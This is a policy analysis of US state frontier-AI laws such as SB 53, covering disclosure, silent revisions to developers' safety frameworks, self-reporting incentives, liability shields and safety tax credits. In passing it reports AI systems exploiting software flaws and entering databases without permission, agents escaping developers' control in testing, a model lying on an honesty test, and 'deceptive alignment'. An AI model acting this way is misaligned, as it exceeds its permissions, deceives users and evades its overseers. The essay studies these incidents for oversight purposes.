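The reasoning behind SB 53 is called "trust but verify", a phrase from the study by Bommasani and colleagues. Lawmakers trust companies to design their own safeguards. Ziosi and co-authors argued that, in return, companies should disclose the evidence behind those safeguards, and officials should be able to check the companies' claims. The accumulated evidence will help lawmakers write better rules later, when they know more about which risks are serious and which safeguards work.

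SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. California officials receive incident reports and summaries written by the companies, plus any information whistleblowers bring them. The act gives no official the right to test a model or inspect a developer's records, although the attorney general could seek documents in a lawsuit. Ziosi's report accepts that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and better information about serious incidents, and that further policy should follow SB 53.

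The same report notes that models have already exploited previously unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. These incidents make the evidence more valuable, but they also weaken the case for waiting for more. Some contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the subject. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the California study, is now at Anthropic, and Michael Chen works for the Office of Emergency Services.

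John Bailey reached a similar conclusion in the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three laws. He argued that mandated transparency holds developers to their safety commitments and is the right place to start with a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. OpenAI's release of o1 in September 2024 offers some support. The model improved its answers by spending more computing power on each question. A rule written early that year to specify tests for newly trained models might not have accounted for how much computing power a model could use per question.

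This is a good argument against naming specific measures in a statute, but a weaker one against a performance standard. Such a standard could forbid companies from releasing a model that gives a novice expert-level help with a biological weapon, and let them choose the safeguard. It would need a reliable way to measure that help, which may not exist, but a new training method wouldn't make it obsolete. A disclosure law can also go out of date, because it has to define whom it covers, and all three states' definitions rely on a fixed number of computing operations.

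### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan had criticised that kind of threshold before SB 53 passed, pointing out that no research had found that models become dangerous at 10²⁶ operations. The drafters of SB 1047 had chosen the figure as a rough way to catch the next generation of models, assuming that more training makes a model more capable. Then o1 showed that computing power used to answer questions could also make a model more capable. A smaller version, o1-mini, was almost certainly below the threshold but beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

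The computing threshold is also hard to apply. It isn't obvious whether to count the computing power used to generate training data with models, or the power spent on training runs that fail and restart from an earlier point. A developer might also use a model above the threshold to find a much more efficient design, then use that design to train a powerful successor below the threshold. States with the same threshold in their statutes could answer these questions differently, and companies would have a reason to arrange their training to stay just under it. As computing gets cheaper, the threshold also gradually covers models that are nowhere near the frontier.

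They propose instead to cover companies based on their total annual spending on AI research or computing power. They estimated that five to ten American firms were working at the frontier, which makes the right companies easier to identify than the right models. American regulators already supervise banks and insurers at the company level, partly because their products change quickly. A company-wide rule can also cover risks that don't come from any one model's properties, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system or the theft of a secret training method.

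SB 53 applies its revenue test to the company and counts the operations used in reinforcement learning, which deals with part of the o1 problem. But the framework and the transparency reports apply only to frontier models. If the largest developer released a small, very capable model below the threshold, it would not have to publish a transparency report on it, and the act merely encourages companies to report incidents involving such models. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

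A spending threshold would cover the start-up with $3 billion and no sales but miss a small company that found a cheap way to build something dangerous. For now, the cost of frontier training keeps this gap fairly small, but the legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim company-based rules should be the only ones.

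Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, objected to concentrating on developers, arguing that managing risks in the industries that use AI is just as important. A hospital or bank knows things about its own systems that no developer could. Ball and Ramakrishnan responded to this general approach by arguing that rules on use can burden developers too, since customers who face high compliance costs buy less AI. Rules for hospitals and banks also wouldn't address a model that escapes control during its developer's internal use, before it has any customers.

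## Whether disclosure changes behaviour

A disclosure rule makes people safer only if the company produces accurate information, somebody reads it, that reader can do something the company cares about, and the company responds by reducing the risk. Suppose a factory must publish how much of a toxic chemical it releases. Nothing improves if the factory guesses the figure, if nobody looks it up, or if those who do can't put pressure on the factory. The factory might also respond by changing how it estimates the figure while releasing just as much.

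The whole process can be unlikely to succeed even when each step is likely to. If each of the four steps had a 70% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance of all four succeeding would be 24%.

### Evidence from other industries

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report publicly how much of each listed chemical they release each year, but the law doesn't limit the amount. Reported releases fell by nearly half in the first decade.

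Some of the pressure seems to have come from investors. James Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day in 1989 when the government first published the figures. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. Home buyers apparently reacted less. Linda Bui and Christopher Mayer (2003), in *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities*, found that publishing the figures had almost no effect on house prices in Massachusetts.

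The inventory probably caused only part of the drop. Nobody had comparable figures from before it began, and it covered manufacturers across the country at once, so researchers have no good comparison group. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990. In addition, companies estimate their own releases. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported drops didn't always appear in the readings.

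Drinking water reports are a cleaner test of disclosure. From the late 1990s, American water suppliers had to tell customers each year about any violations of drinking water rules, and larger suppliers had to mail the report to every customer. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003. The mailing requirement led the suppliers it covered to cut total violations by 30% to 44% and serious health violations by 40% to 57%. Households can rarely switch water companies, so the pressure must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from complaints to local officials.

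The most famous success story for disclosure, restaurant hygiene grading, has held up badly. In 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants grades of A, B or C to display in their windows. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie compared the county with the rest of California in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) and concluded that the grades had cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. Using better data and methods, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader found no evidence that grading had reduced illness in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). A salmonella outbreak had hit southern California especially hard before grading began, and the fall in illness when it ended looked like an effect of the grades.

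Grades can also become uninformative when almost every business gets the same one. Ho had earlier reported in *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) that nearly every restaurant in San Diego received an A.

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider (2011) argued in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that disclosure laws usually fail. For these laws to work, lawmakers have to choose the right information, companies have to present it clearly, and people have to notice it, understand it and use it in a decision. Most people don't, because the documents are long and there are too many of them. Legislators keep passing such laws because they cost the government little and attract little opposition. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers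 in every thousand opened the licence agreement.

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil had already offered a more hopeful account in *Full Disclosure* (2007), which compared eighteen disclosure policies. They agreed that many fail, but argued that the ones that work fit into decisions people are already making, as when a diner sees a grade on the door before choosing where to eat. They said the company must also be able to see that people are reacting and find it worthwhile to improve. The re-analysis of Los Angeles weakens their case, because the county's grades were one of their best examples. But their account still explains why a mailed notice of a water violation might work when a licence agreement doesn't.

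Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism is strongest for disclosures that ordinary consumers have to read themselves. Most people will never read an AI developer's safety framework, and they don't need to as long as specialists read it and can make the developer respond.

### What developers reveal

The longest-running measure of openness in the industry is a yearly index that scores AI companies on 100 indicators, covering topics such as training data, computing power, safety tests and how people use the models. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) reported in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025.

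Both swings look larger than they were. Much of the 2024 gain came from a change of method. The researchers began asking companies to submit reports, and the companies published information they had never been asked for before. For the 2025 edition, the team replaced many indicators, added some secretive companies and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several other indicators harder to satisfy. Among companies that appeared in both years, Anthropic lost 5 points and Google lost 6, which a stricter test might explain. OpenAI's loss of 14 points and Meta's loss of 29, half its score, are harder to explain by the test alone. Some companies clearly disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

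Companies publish many safety test results, but outsiders often can't tell how far to trust them. Wan and colleagues found that developers say too little about their methods for others to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so a model may score well because it has already seen the questions. Training compute was among the least disclosed items, so outsiders often can't check whether a model is above SB 53's computing threshold.

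All these scores predate SB 53, which now requires large developers to publish some of what they used to withhold. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, according to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) concedes that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if nobody outside can check. But it considers the incentive to mislead weak, because regulators can use the written reports if the claims turn out to be false. That is reasonable, but it only works if someone eventually obtains the facts needed to check the reports.

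California subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026 and sued the company in November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of AI agents during testing more than 80 times, while it had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. If those figures are right, the state's legal demand revealed about three times as many incidents as OpenAI had made public. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Most of the incidents may have fallen outside SB 53's reporting duty, which didn't cover even the Hugging Face breach, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

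Honest disclosure can also cost a company more than the fine for staying silent. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) makes this point about California's separate law on training data, which carries penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A developer that admits to training on pirated books might face a copyright suit for far more, so it may rationally choose to break the disclosure law. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is much higher, but a frank account of a dangerous capability could still help a future plaintiff claim far more than that.

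### Whether readers can follow the changes

A safety framework is only useful as a promise if readers notice when the company changes it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tested whether they could. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven of the developers had issued more than one version, which gave twelve pairs of consecutive versions, and Zhu traced 710 commitments across these pairs. The commitments ranged from firm promises to run a test to statements that the company may consult outsiders. Zhu called a change material if it affected, for example, what the commitment covered, how binding it was or what would happen when a model crossed a danger threshold.

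Zhu then compared each material change with the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. A change counted as announced if a reader of that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It was partly announced if the account mentioned only the general kind of commitment, and silent if the account didn't mention even that. This gives two versions of what Zhu calls the silent revision rate:

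*strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes*

*lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes*

Companies had published an account for eight of the twelve revisions, which contained 392 material changes. Of these, 118 were silent and 134 were partly announced. The strict rate, which counts both groups, was therefore 64%, and the lenient rate, which counts only the silent changes, was 30%.

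| Revision | Company's account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | List of changes | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | List of changes | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | List of changes | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | List of changes | 81 | 67% | 42% |
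| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | List of changes | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | Prose | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | None | 88 | – | – |

The overall rates leave out the companies' best and worst disclosure practices. They exclude xAI's 88 changes because the company gave no account of any of its four revisions. Counting those changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71%. Anthropic has published a redline, a copy of the text with every edit marked, for five of its revisions. Zhu treated those revisions as having no silent changes and didn't trace them for the main figures. Anthropic didn't publish a redline for its largest revision, which loosened several of its unilateral commitments.

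Zhu found that 75% of material changes to companies' existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. In one case, Google DeepMind had given doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of its danger threshold for models that speed up AI research. The new version dropped the figure and referred only to "historical rates", while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

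The 75% figure excludes 173 entirely new commitments. When these are included, weakenings make up about 48% of all material changes, so the figure doesn't mean that frameworks are shrinking. A weaker commitment isn't always less safe, since a company may sensibly drop a test that doesn't work. It is more troubling that companies were quieter about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. By the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, against 52% of strengthenings, and weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight revisions. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide them, because changelog writers may simply be keen to describe what they have added.

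The exact percentages deserve some caution. Zhu, the sole author, wrote the coding rules, Claude models helped with the first round of coding, and no other person coded the changes independently. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies studied, although the results do not favour it. When two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments, they agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material but much less about which ones the company had announced. Agreement on announcements was about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. They mostly disagreed about whether a change was announced or only partly announced, so the lenient rate is more reliable than the strict one. Counting changes by section of the document instead of by commitment lowers the rates to 49% and 20%.

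Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list each material change and state its direction. SB 53 requires them to justify changes to a framework, but not to list them all. A redline would satisfy the proposed duty, though it can bury an important edit among trivial ones. In the eight revisions, accounts with more separate items tended to omit less, but longer accounts weren't much better.

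The proposal is sensible and would take little effort. It may matter less than it seems, because anyone who has both versions can now have an AI model compare them, much as Zhu did. A list of changes helps most when the old version is no longer available. The changelog for Anthropic's separate legal compliance framework describes four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so readers can't check the changelog against them. Requiring developers to keep every version online would fix that more directly.

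### Whether anyone can make a developer respond

Customers have little reason to act on what developers disclose about risks that fall mainly on other people. A bank that buys an AI model to write software wants it to be reliable, and may well care whether it leaks data. But if the same model helps a stranger build a biological weapon, the bank suffers no more than anyone else. Choosing a developer with stricter safeguards against that would cost the bank something and protect mainly other people. Disclosure doesn't remove this externality, which was the original justification for regulation.

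Concern for reputation does have a modest effect on developers. Five large developers in the transparency index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) scored near the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. xAI shared the lowest score, 14 out of 100, so even this modest effect doesn't extend to every developer.

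Watchdogs can catch a company that breaks a precise promise. In August 2025, xAI committed in its framework not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI replied that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Anyone could see the problem because the promise contained a number, but xAI had already released the model.

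SB 53 was meant to make such promises legally enforceable, and the first public disputes about it have involved OpenAI. In February 2026 a nonprofit watchdog, the Midas Project, alleged that the company had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI said that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026), which made its position easier to defend than if the promise had been clear.

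The second dispute concerns a clearer promise. In May, OpenAI published a framework under which it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company then released three models, including GPT-6 Astra, without publishing any tiers. OpenAI had assessed them under an older framework, which the Midas Project, a watchdog, said had no category for loss of control. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. The Midas Project had read the documents closely and found an apparent gap, but only the attorney general can sue under the act.

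The attorney general sued OpenAI in November over its testing practices, using California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The complaint relies partly on the allegation that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading. Published promises can therefore have legal consequences beyond SB 53's penalties, which gives developers another reason to keep them vague.

Companies have responded to the new laws by publishing more. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI produced fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the index, and the frameworks earned grades from B− for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral. The reviewers complained that some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could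 halt a release. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation, but Zhu used a different method and found a similar problem. Revisions repeatedly removed the numbers from danger thresholds.

There is much less evidence that disclosure has made companies safer. SB 53's duty to justify changes took effect at the start of 2026, and the strict silent revision rate was 60% in the three revisions before that date and 67% in the five after it. This gives no sign that the law worked, though eight revisions are too few to show that it failed. A large effect would also be surprising because, as CSIS observed, the state laws that passed largely copied existing industry practice.

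Disclosure may prove most useful to lawmakers, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* defends SB 53 in that hope. According to Fortune (2026), even OpenAI argued in August 2026 that the rules should go beyond reporting, although a large company may also benefit from rules that smaller competitors struggle to meet. If disclosure works by informing lawmakers, it changes developers' behaviour only when a stronger law follows, which could take years.

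Frontier AI clearly meets only one of the four conditions for disclosure to work, which is that capable people read what developers publish. The information is incomplete and largely unchecked, and most of its readers have little power over the company. There is little evidence on whether developers respond by reducing risk and not just by rewriting documents. Customers of the Massachusetts water suppliers could learn from the reports that a supplier had broken a legal standard for safe water, whereas a reader of an AI safety framework can learn only that the developer has broken a standard it chose for itself.

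## Rewarding developers for openness and safety

A disclosure rule can only cover information that lawmakers know to ask for, but a reward gives companies a reason to disclose information that officials might never have found. Economists have explained why companies might volunteer good news and how to get them to admit bad news.

### When silence gives a company away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that companies may reveal the quality of their products without any law requiring it. Suppose five firms sell products of quality 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and customers will pay $1 for each point of quality they expect. If no firm reveals its product's quality, customers expect average quality and pay every firm $3.

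The firm with quality 5 can do better by proving its quality and charging $5. Customers then know that the four silent firms average 2.5, so the firm with quality 4 gains by proving its quality too. This lowers the average of the silent firms to 2, so the firm with quality 3 does the same. The last two firms now average 1.5, so the firm with quality 2 also proves its quality. Only the worst firm stays silent, and customers can infer its quality from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

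It depends on customers being able to check firms' claims. If a firm can claim any quality without proof, all five will claim to be a 5, customers will ignore the claims, and the price will go back to $3. Many AI developers' safety claims come close to being uncheckable, since outsiders often can't repeat the tests behind them.

Customers also have to know that a silent firm is withholding something. Suppose there are ten firms, two at each quality level from 1 to 5, and one of each pair has never tested its product. The five untested firms have nothing to reveal, and customers can't distinguish them from a firm that tested its product, found a quality of 1 or 2, and kept quiet. Those seven silent firms have an average quality of about 2.6, so the firm that found a quality of 2 earns more by keeping quiet.

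In this example a firm loses nothing by testing, because it can hide a bad result. An AI developer can't be sure of hiding one, because a court may order it to hand over its results, and a plaintiff may use them to show that it knew about a danger. The developer may therefore prefer not to run the test. A reward for publishing good results doesn't solve this problem, but a law that requires the test does, because a company that publishes nothing can no longer claim not to know the result.

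In the example, the best firm discloses because it can then charge $5. But AI customers have little reason to pay for safeguards that mainly protect strangers, so even perfect information about safety might not start the process. If customers won't pay more for safety, the government has to provide the reward.

### A lower fine for companies that confess

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how to get companies to report their own violations. Suppose the fine for a violation is $10 million and the authorities catch 20% of violators. A company that stays silent pays $2 million on average. If the fine is $1.9 million for companies that report themselves, reporting is slightly cheaper, so they report. They are hardly more tempted to break the rule, because a violation still costs them about $2 million.

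Enforcement also becomes cheaper when violators confess. Suppose 20 out of 100 companies break the rule and each investigation costs $1 million. Without confessions, the authorities have to investigate 20 companies at random to catch a fifth of the violators, which costs $20 million. If all the violators confess, only 80 companies remain to be checked, and investigating a fifth of them costs $16 million. Companies that dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a known amount instead of facing the chance of a large fine.

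The authorities have to keep investigating even though, in the model, they now find only innocent companies, because companies confess only if they are likely enough to be caught. If the chance of getting caught fell to 5%, staying silent would cost $500,000 on average, and nobody would pay $1.9 million to confess. A discount therefore makes enforcement cheaper but can't replace it. California's SB 53 offers no discount for companies that come forward, and its $1 million maximum fine leaves little room for one. With a 20% chance of detection, a company would confess only if that reduced its fine to less than $200,000.

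The simple model also assumes that every violator faces the same odds of getting caught. In practice, a company may learn its odds after breaking the rule, for instance because a journalist starts asking questions. Suppose half of violators learn that their chance is 5% and the other half that it is 35%. The first group stays silent and expects to pay $500,000. The second confesses and pays $1.9 million instead of an expected $3.5 million. For a company deciding whether to break the rule, the discount therefore lowers the expected penalty from $2 million to $1.2 million, which weakens deterrence.

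One remedy is a smaller discount. *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting* found that, in a simple case, the best discount shrinks as violators' chances of getting caught differ more. In this example, the second group would still confess with a fine of $3.4 million, and the expected cost of a violation would rise back to $1.95 million.

For a frontier developer, the fine may be the smallest cost of confessing to a violation. Suppose the fine is $10 million, and news of the violation would cost the developer another $50 million in lawsuits and lost business. If the chance of being caught is 20%, staying silent costs $12 million on average. Confessing in public costs at least $50 million, even if the authorities waive the whole fine.

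Confidentiality closes this gap. If nobody outside the government learns of the report, the company faces only the fine, and it would come forward even if it had to pay the full $10 million. This is a strong argument for SB 53's decision to exempt incident reports from public records requests. But secrecy harms the people who would have sued, or bought from someone else, had they known. A developer could also report an incident in vague terms and later cite the report as proof that it had been open with the authorities, so the protection ought to depend on how complete the report is.

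In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, Brundage prefers a federal law that combines fines for breaking specific safety standards with incentives to report mistakes honestly. Kaplow and Shavell's result supports that combination if the fines are large enough for a self-reporting discount to matter.

### Protection from lawsuits

The most valuable reward American lawmakers have offered developers is a liability shield, or safe harbour, which protects a company from paying damages. The main proposals set quite different conditions for it.

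| Bill | What the developer does | What it gets | How it could game the bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813, as first debated in 2025 | Has a private body certify its model | A defence against claims for injury and property damage, unless it intended the harm | Choose the most lenient certifier |
| The RISE Act, US Senate, 2025 | Publishes documents describing the model and keeps them up to date | Immunity for errors when a professional, such as a doctor, uses the product for a client | Publish uninformative documents |
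| Illinois's SB 3444, 2026 | Publishes a safety protocol and a report, and follows the protocol before release | Immunity for the largest harms, unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly | Write a vague protocol, or treat a new model as no riskier than an old one |

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), sharply criticized the bill's original version for offering "near total immunity". A company could notice serious faults in a certified self-driving system, put its cars on the road anyway and owe nothing to the family of a pedestrian they killed. Companies would lose this protection only for intentional misconduct, so they also had a reason not to look for dangers they might later be accused of ignoring. A badly designed reward can therefore discourage the testing that openness depends on.

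The committee's staff also expected certifiers to compete for customers by lowering their standards. The attorney general could revoke a certifier's status, but the staff doubted that the office could monitor certifiers continuously. Fathom, the group that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier.

Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, agreed to weaken the shield to a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume that a certified developer had taken due care unless evidence showed otherwise. Even a presumption could lead developers to take fewer precautions. In the earlier example of a $60 million precaution, high-harm developers took it only if their chance of having to pay for an accident was above 60%. A presumption that lowered the chance from 70% to 50% would lead them to drop the precaution unless the certifier required it. The public's safety would then depend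 on how well the certifier chose its conditions.

The bill the governor signed in September 2026 no longer contained the presumption. The final text, on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state to set criteria by 2028 for recognising expert auditors, but leaves developers free to ignore them. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Consumer lawyers had pointed out in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company followed good safety standards, so the law may give audited companies very little they didn't already have.

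The RISE Act has a narrower purpose. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced it in June 2025 (U.S. Congress, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, 2025). According to congress.wiki, the developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the product and its known risks, and a model specification, parts of which it could redact. Lummis's office argued that legal uncertainty discourages investment in AI for professionals (*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*).

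This bargain at least gives the information to people who can use it, since a doctor can decide not to rely on a tool with a worrying model card. But the developer doesn't have to make the product any safer, and a patient harmed by its error may have nobody to sue but the doctor. The bill would also rarely apply to catastrophes, which seldom involve a professional serving a client.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026) would have shielded a developer from lawsuits when its model helped cause death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. A careless developer could therefore have been sued over an accident that killed 60 people but not over one that killed 100.

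The bill required little in return. The safety protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of matters such as testing and danger thresholds, and the developer could redact proprietary information. It could skip the documents for a new model if it didn't reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially in capability or risk from one it had already evaluated. A developer could also qualify by accepting the EU's code of practice or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing, provided it had a similar protocol.

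Such a shield would change less than it seems to in a trillion-dollar catastrophe, because the developer couldn't pay most of the damages anyway. It would matter much more in a $2 billion accident, where a large developer could pay in full and the bill would therefore have removed an effective deterrent.

### The dispute over shields

*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported in April that OpenAI supported SB 3444 and that Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that the law on highly dangerous activities usually ignores whether a company intended harm, so protecting developers from liability for anything short of recklessness sets a very low standard. OpenAI said that the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

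A month later OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the shield. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quoted the company as saying it had been "silent" on that provision and that some people had mistaken this for an endorsement. The bill's sponsor had called it "an initiative of OpenAI".

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warned in January against giving companies "something for nothing", such as a broad liability shield in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors, which they thought would leave almost everyone worse off. They thought the case for a shield was strongest where a user knowingly misuses a model and the developer couldn't plausibly have prevented it, even by following best practice. A lawsuit in such a case wouldn't make the developer more careful, because there was nothing more it could have done.

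Supporters of shields reply that companies join a voluntary scheme only if it gives them legal certainty. They have a point, because a company can't be sure what a court will count as reasonable care, and even a successful defence is expensive. Fathom promoted SB 813 as a way to combine legal protection with business incentives, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* also praised the bill's predictability, but warned lawmakers against deciding too early what the rules should be and who should certify compliance.

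The history of SB 813 gives this reply only weak support. Two industry groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill in 2025, even though it then offered near-total immunity. Both objected to the certification scheme itself, and the Chamber also said that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear. In January 2026, TechNet complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives", which sounds like a complaint about the missing shield. Trade groups don't speak for every frontier developer, however.

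Connecticut may provide better evidence. The Connecticut General Assembly (2026) created a pilot programme under which officials can approve up to five verification organisations. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, said in a statement published by Fathom that companies would opt in for the benefits of verification. The pilot should give some indication of how many do.

Some safe harbours spare developers from repeating the same paperwork for several governments, while injured people keep their right to sue. The three state laws on frontier AI let a developer comply by meeting a designated, substantially equivalent federal standard, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains. Illinois adds that the federal standard must require audits at least as rigorous as its own.

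Brundage and colleagues also want a safe harbour for outside testers of AI systems. Developers' terms of service are meant to prevent misuse, but they can make honest researchers fear losing their accounts or facing legal action. Auditors usually have far less money than the companies they examine, so they may turn down the riskiest systems for fear of a lawsuit. The safe harbour would cover only testers who follow responsible disclosure practices, and it would have to ensure that either the auditor or the developer remained liable. Companies could offer researchers much of this protection by contract, without waiting for a law.

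### Tax credits, public purchasing and prestige

Governments can also reward safety with money. In the essay *Catalytic Regulation*, law professor Arbel (2026) proposes a set of such rewards. Arbel's model is Volvo, which let rival carmakers use its three-point seat belt in 1959 and built a worldwide reputation for safety. Arbel also notes that Ford had offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 and gained no competitive edge. A safeguard against biological weapons protects the customer less directly than a seat belt does, so an AI developer would probably need more government help than Volvo did.

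Arbel first proposes a tax credit for safety research, modelled partly on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encouraged companies to develop drugs for rare diseases. Rich companies already had the money for that research but spent it on other things until the credit changed their priorities. Arbel sees the same problem in AI and says OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time but gave it only 1% to 2%.

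The drug law is an encouraging precedent, but it also gave companies seven years of exclusive sales, so its success can't be attributed to the tax credit alone. Regulators could also tell whether a company had produced a working drug, whereas safety research has no comparable test. Arbel acknowledges that many safety benchmarks largely measure how capable a model is, so a developer could present ordinary capability improvements as safety work.

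The cost of a tax credit for safety research depends heavily on its design. Suppose a developer already spends $200 million a year on safety research and a 20% credit persuades it to spend $250 million. If the credit covers all the spending, taxpayers pay $50 million to get $50 million of extra research. If it covers only the increase, they pay $10 million for the same result. Under either design, a company that relabelled $100 million of ordinary reliability research as safety research would collect $20 million without changing its work.

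Arbel proposes audits to prevent this, and also argues that developers already have every reason to invest in capabilities, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy would be irrational. But that argument doesn't address relabelling, which requires no elaborate scheme. A developer with no taxable profit would also gain nothing immediately from an ordinary tax credit unless the government paid it out in cash.

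A second credit would go to customers. A business that chose a certified AI service might get back 10% of what it spent. This would create some of the missing demand for safety. It would also reach foreign developers that sell to Americans, as American energy-efficiency credits led Korean and Japanese manufacturers to redesign their products. Deciding what to certify is difficult. Arbel's criteria include resistance to "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well only while it expects to be tested, but Arbel admits that a full set of criteria may not exist yet. Until it does, the credit could reward companies for training their models to pass a poor test.

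Governments can reward developers through public purchasing without creating a new subsidy. Arbel suggests a charter that would give developers with good safety records priority in federal contracts, faster security clearances and access to government data. Brundage and colleagues would require audits before governments bought AI for sensitive fields such as health and defence, which they see as a middle way between an industry-wide mandate and doing nothing. They acknowledge that not every developer sells to governments. The start-up Safe Superintelligence, for example, doesn't prioritise releasing products. Governments also buy particular products, so a developer could sell them a carefully checked system while using a riskier model internally.

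Arbel also recommends medals and public rankings, which are cheap and supposedly hard to game. The essay cites a federal safety programme that lets workplaces fly a special flag if they meet its standards. These workplaces have injury rates about half their industry's average, but they need a good safety record to join, so this doesn't show that the flag prevented any injuries. Developers can also game rankings, for instance by training a model on questions like those in the test.

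### Whether rewards are easier to pass, and who pays

Arbel argues that rewards suit a deregulatory period because politicians can offer them without restricting American companies. That was a reasonable prediction in April 2026. Transformer reported that industry opposition had already stripped compulsory audits from New York's RAISE Act.

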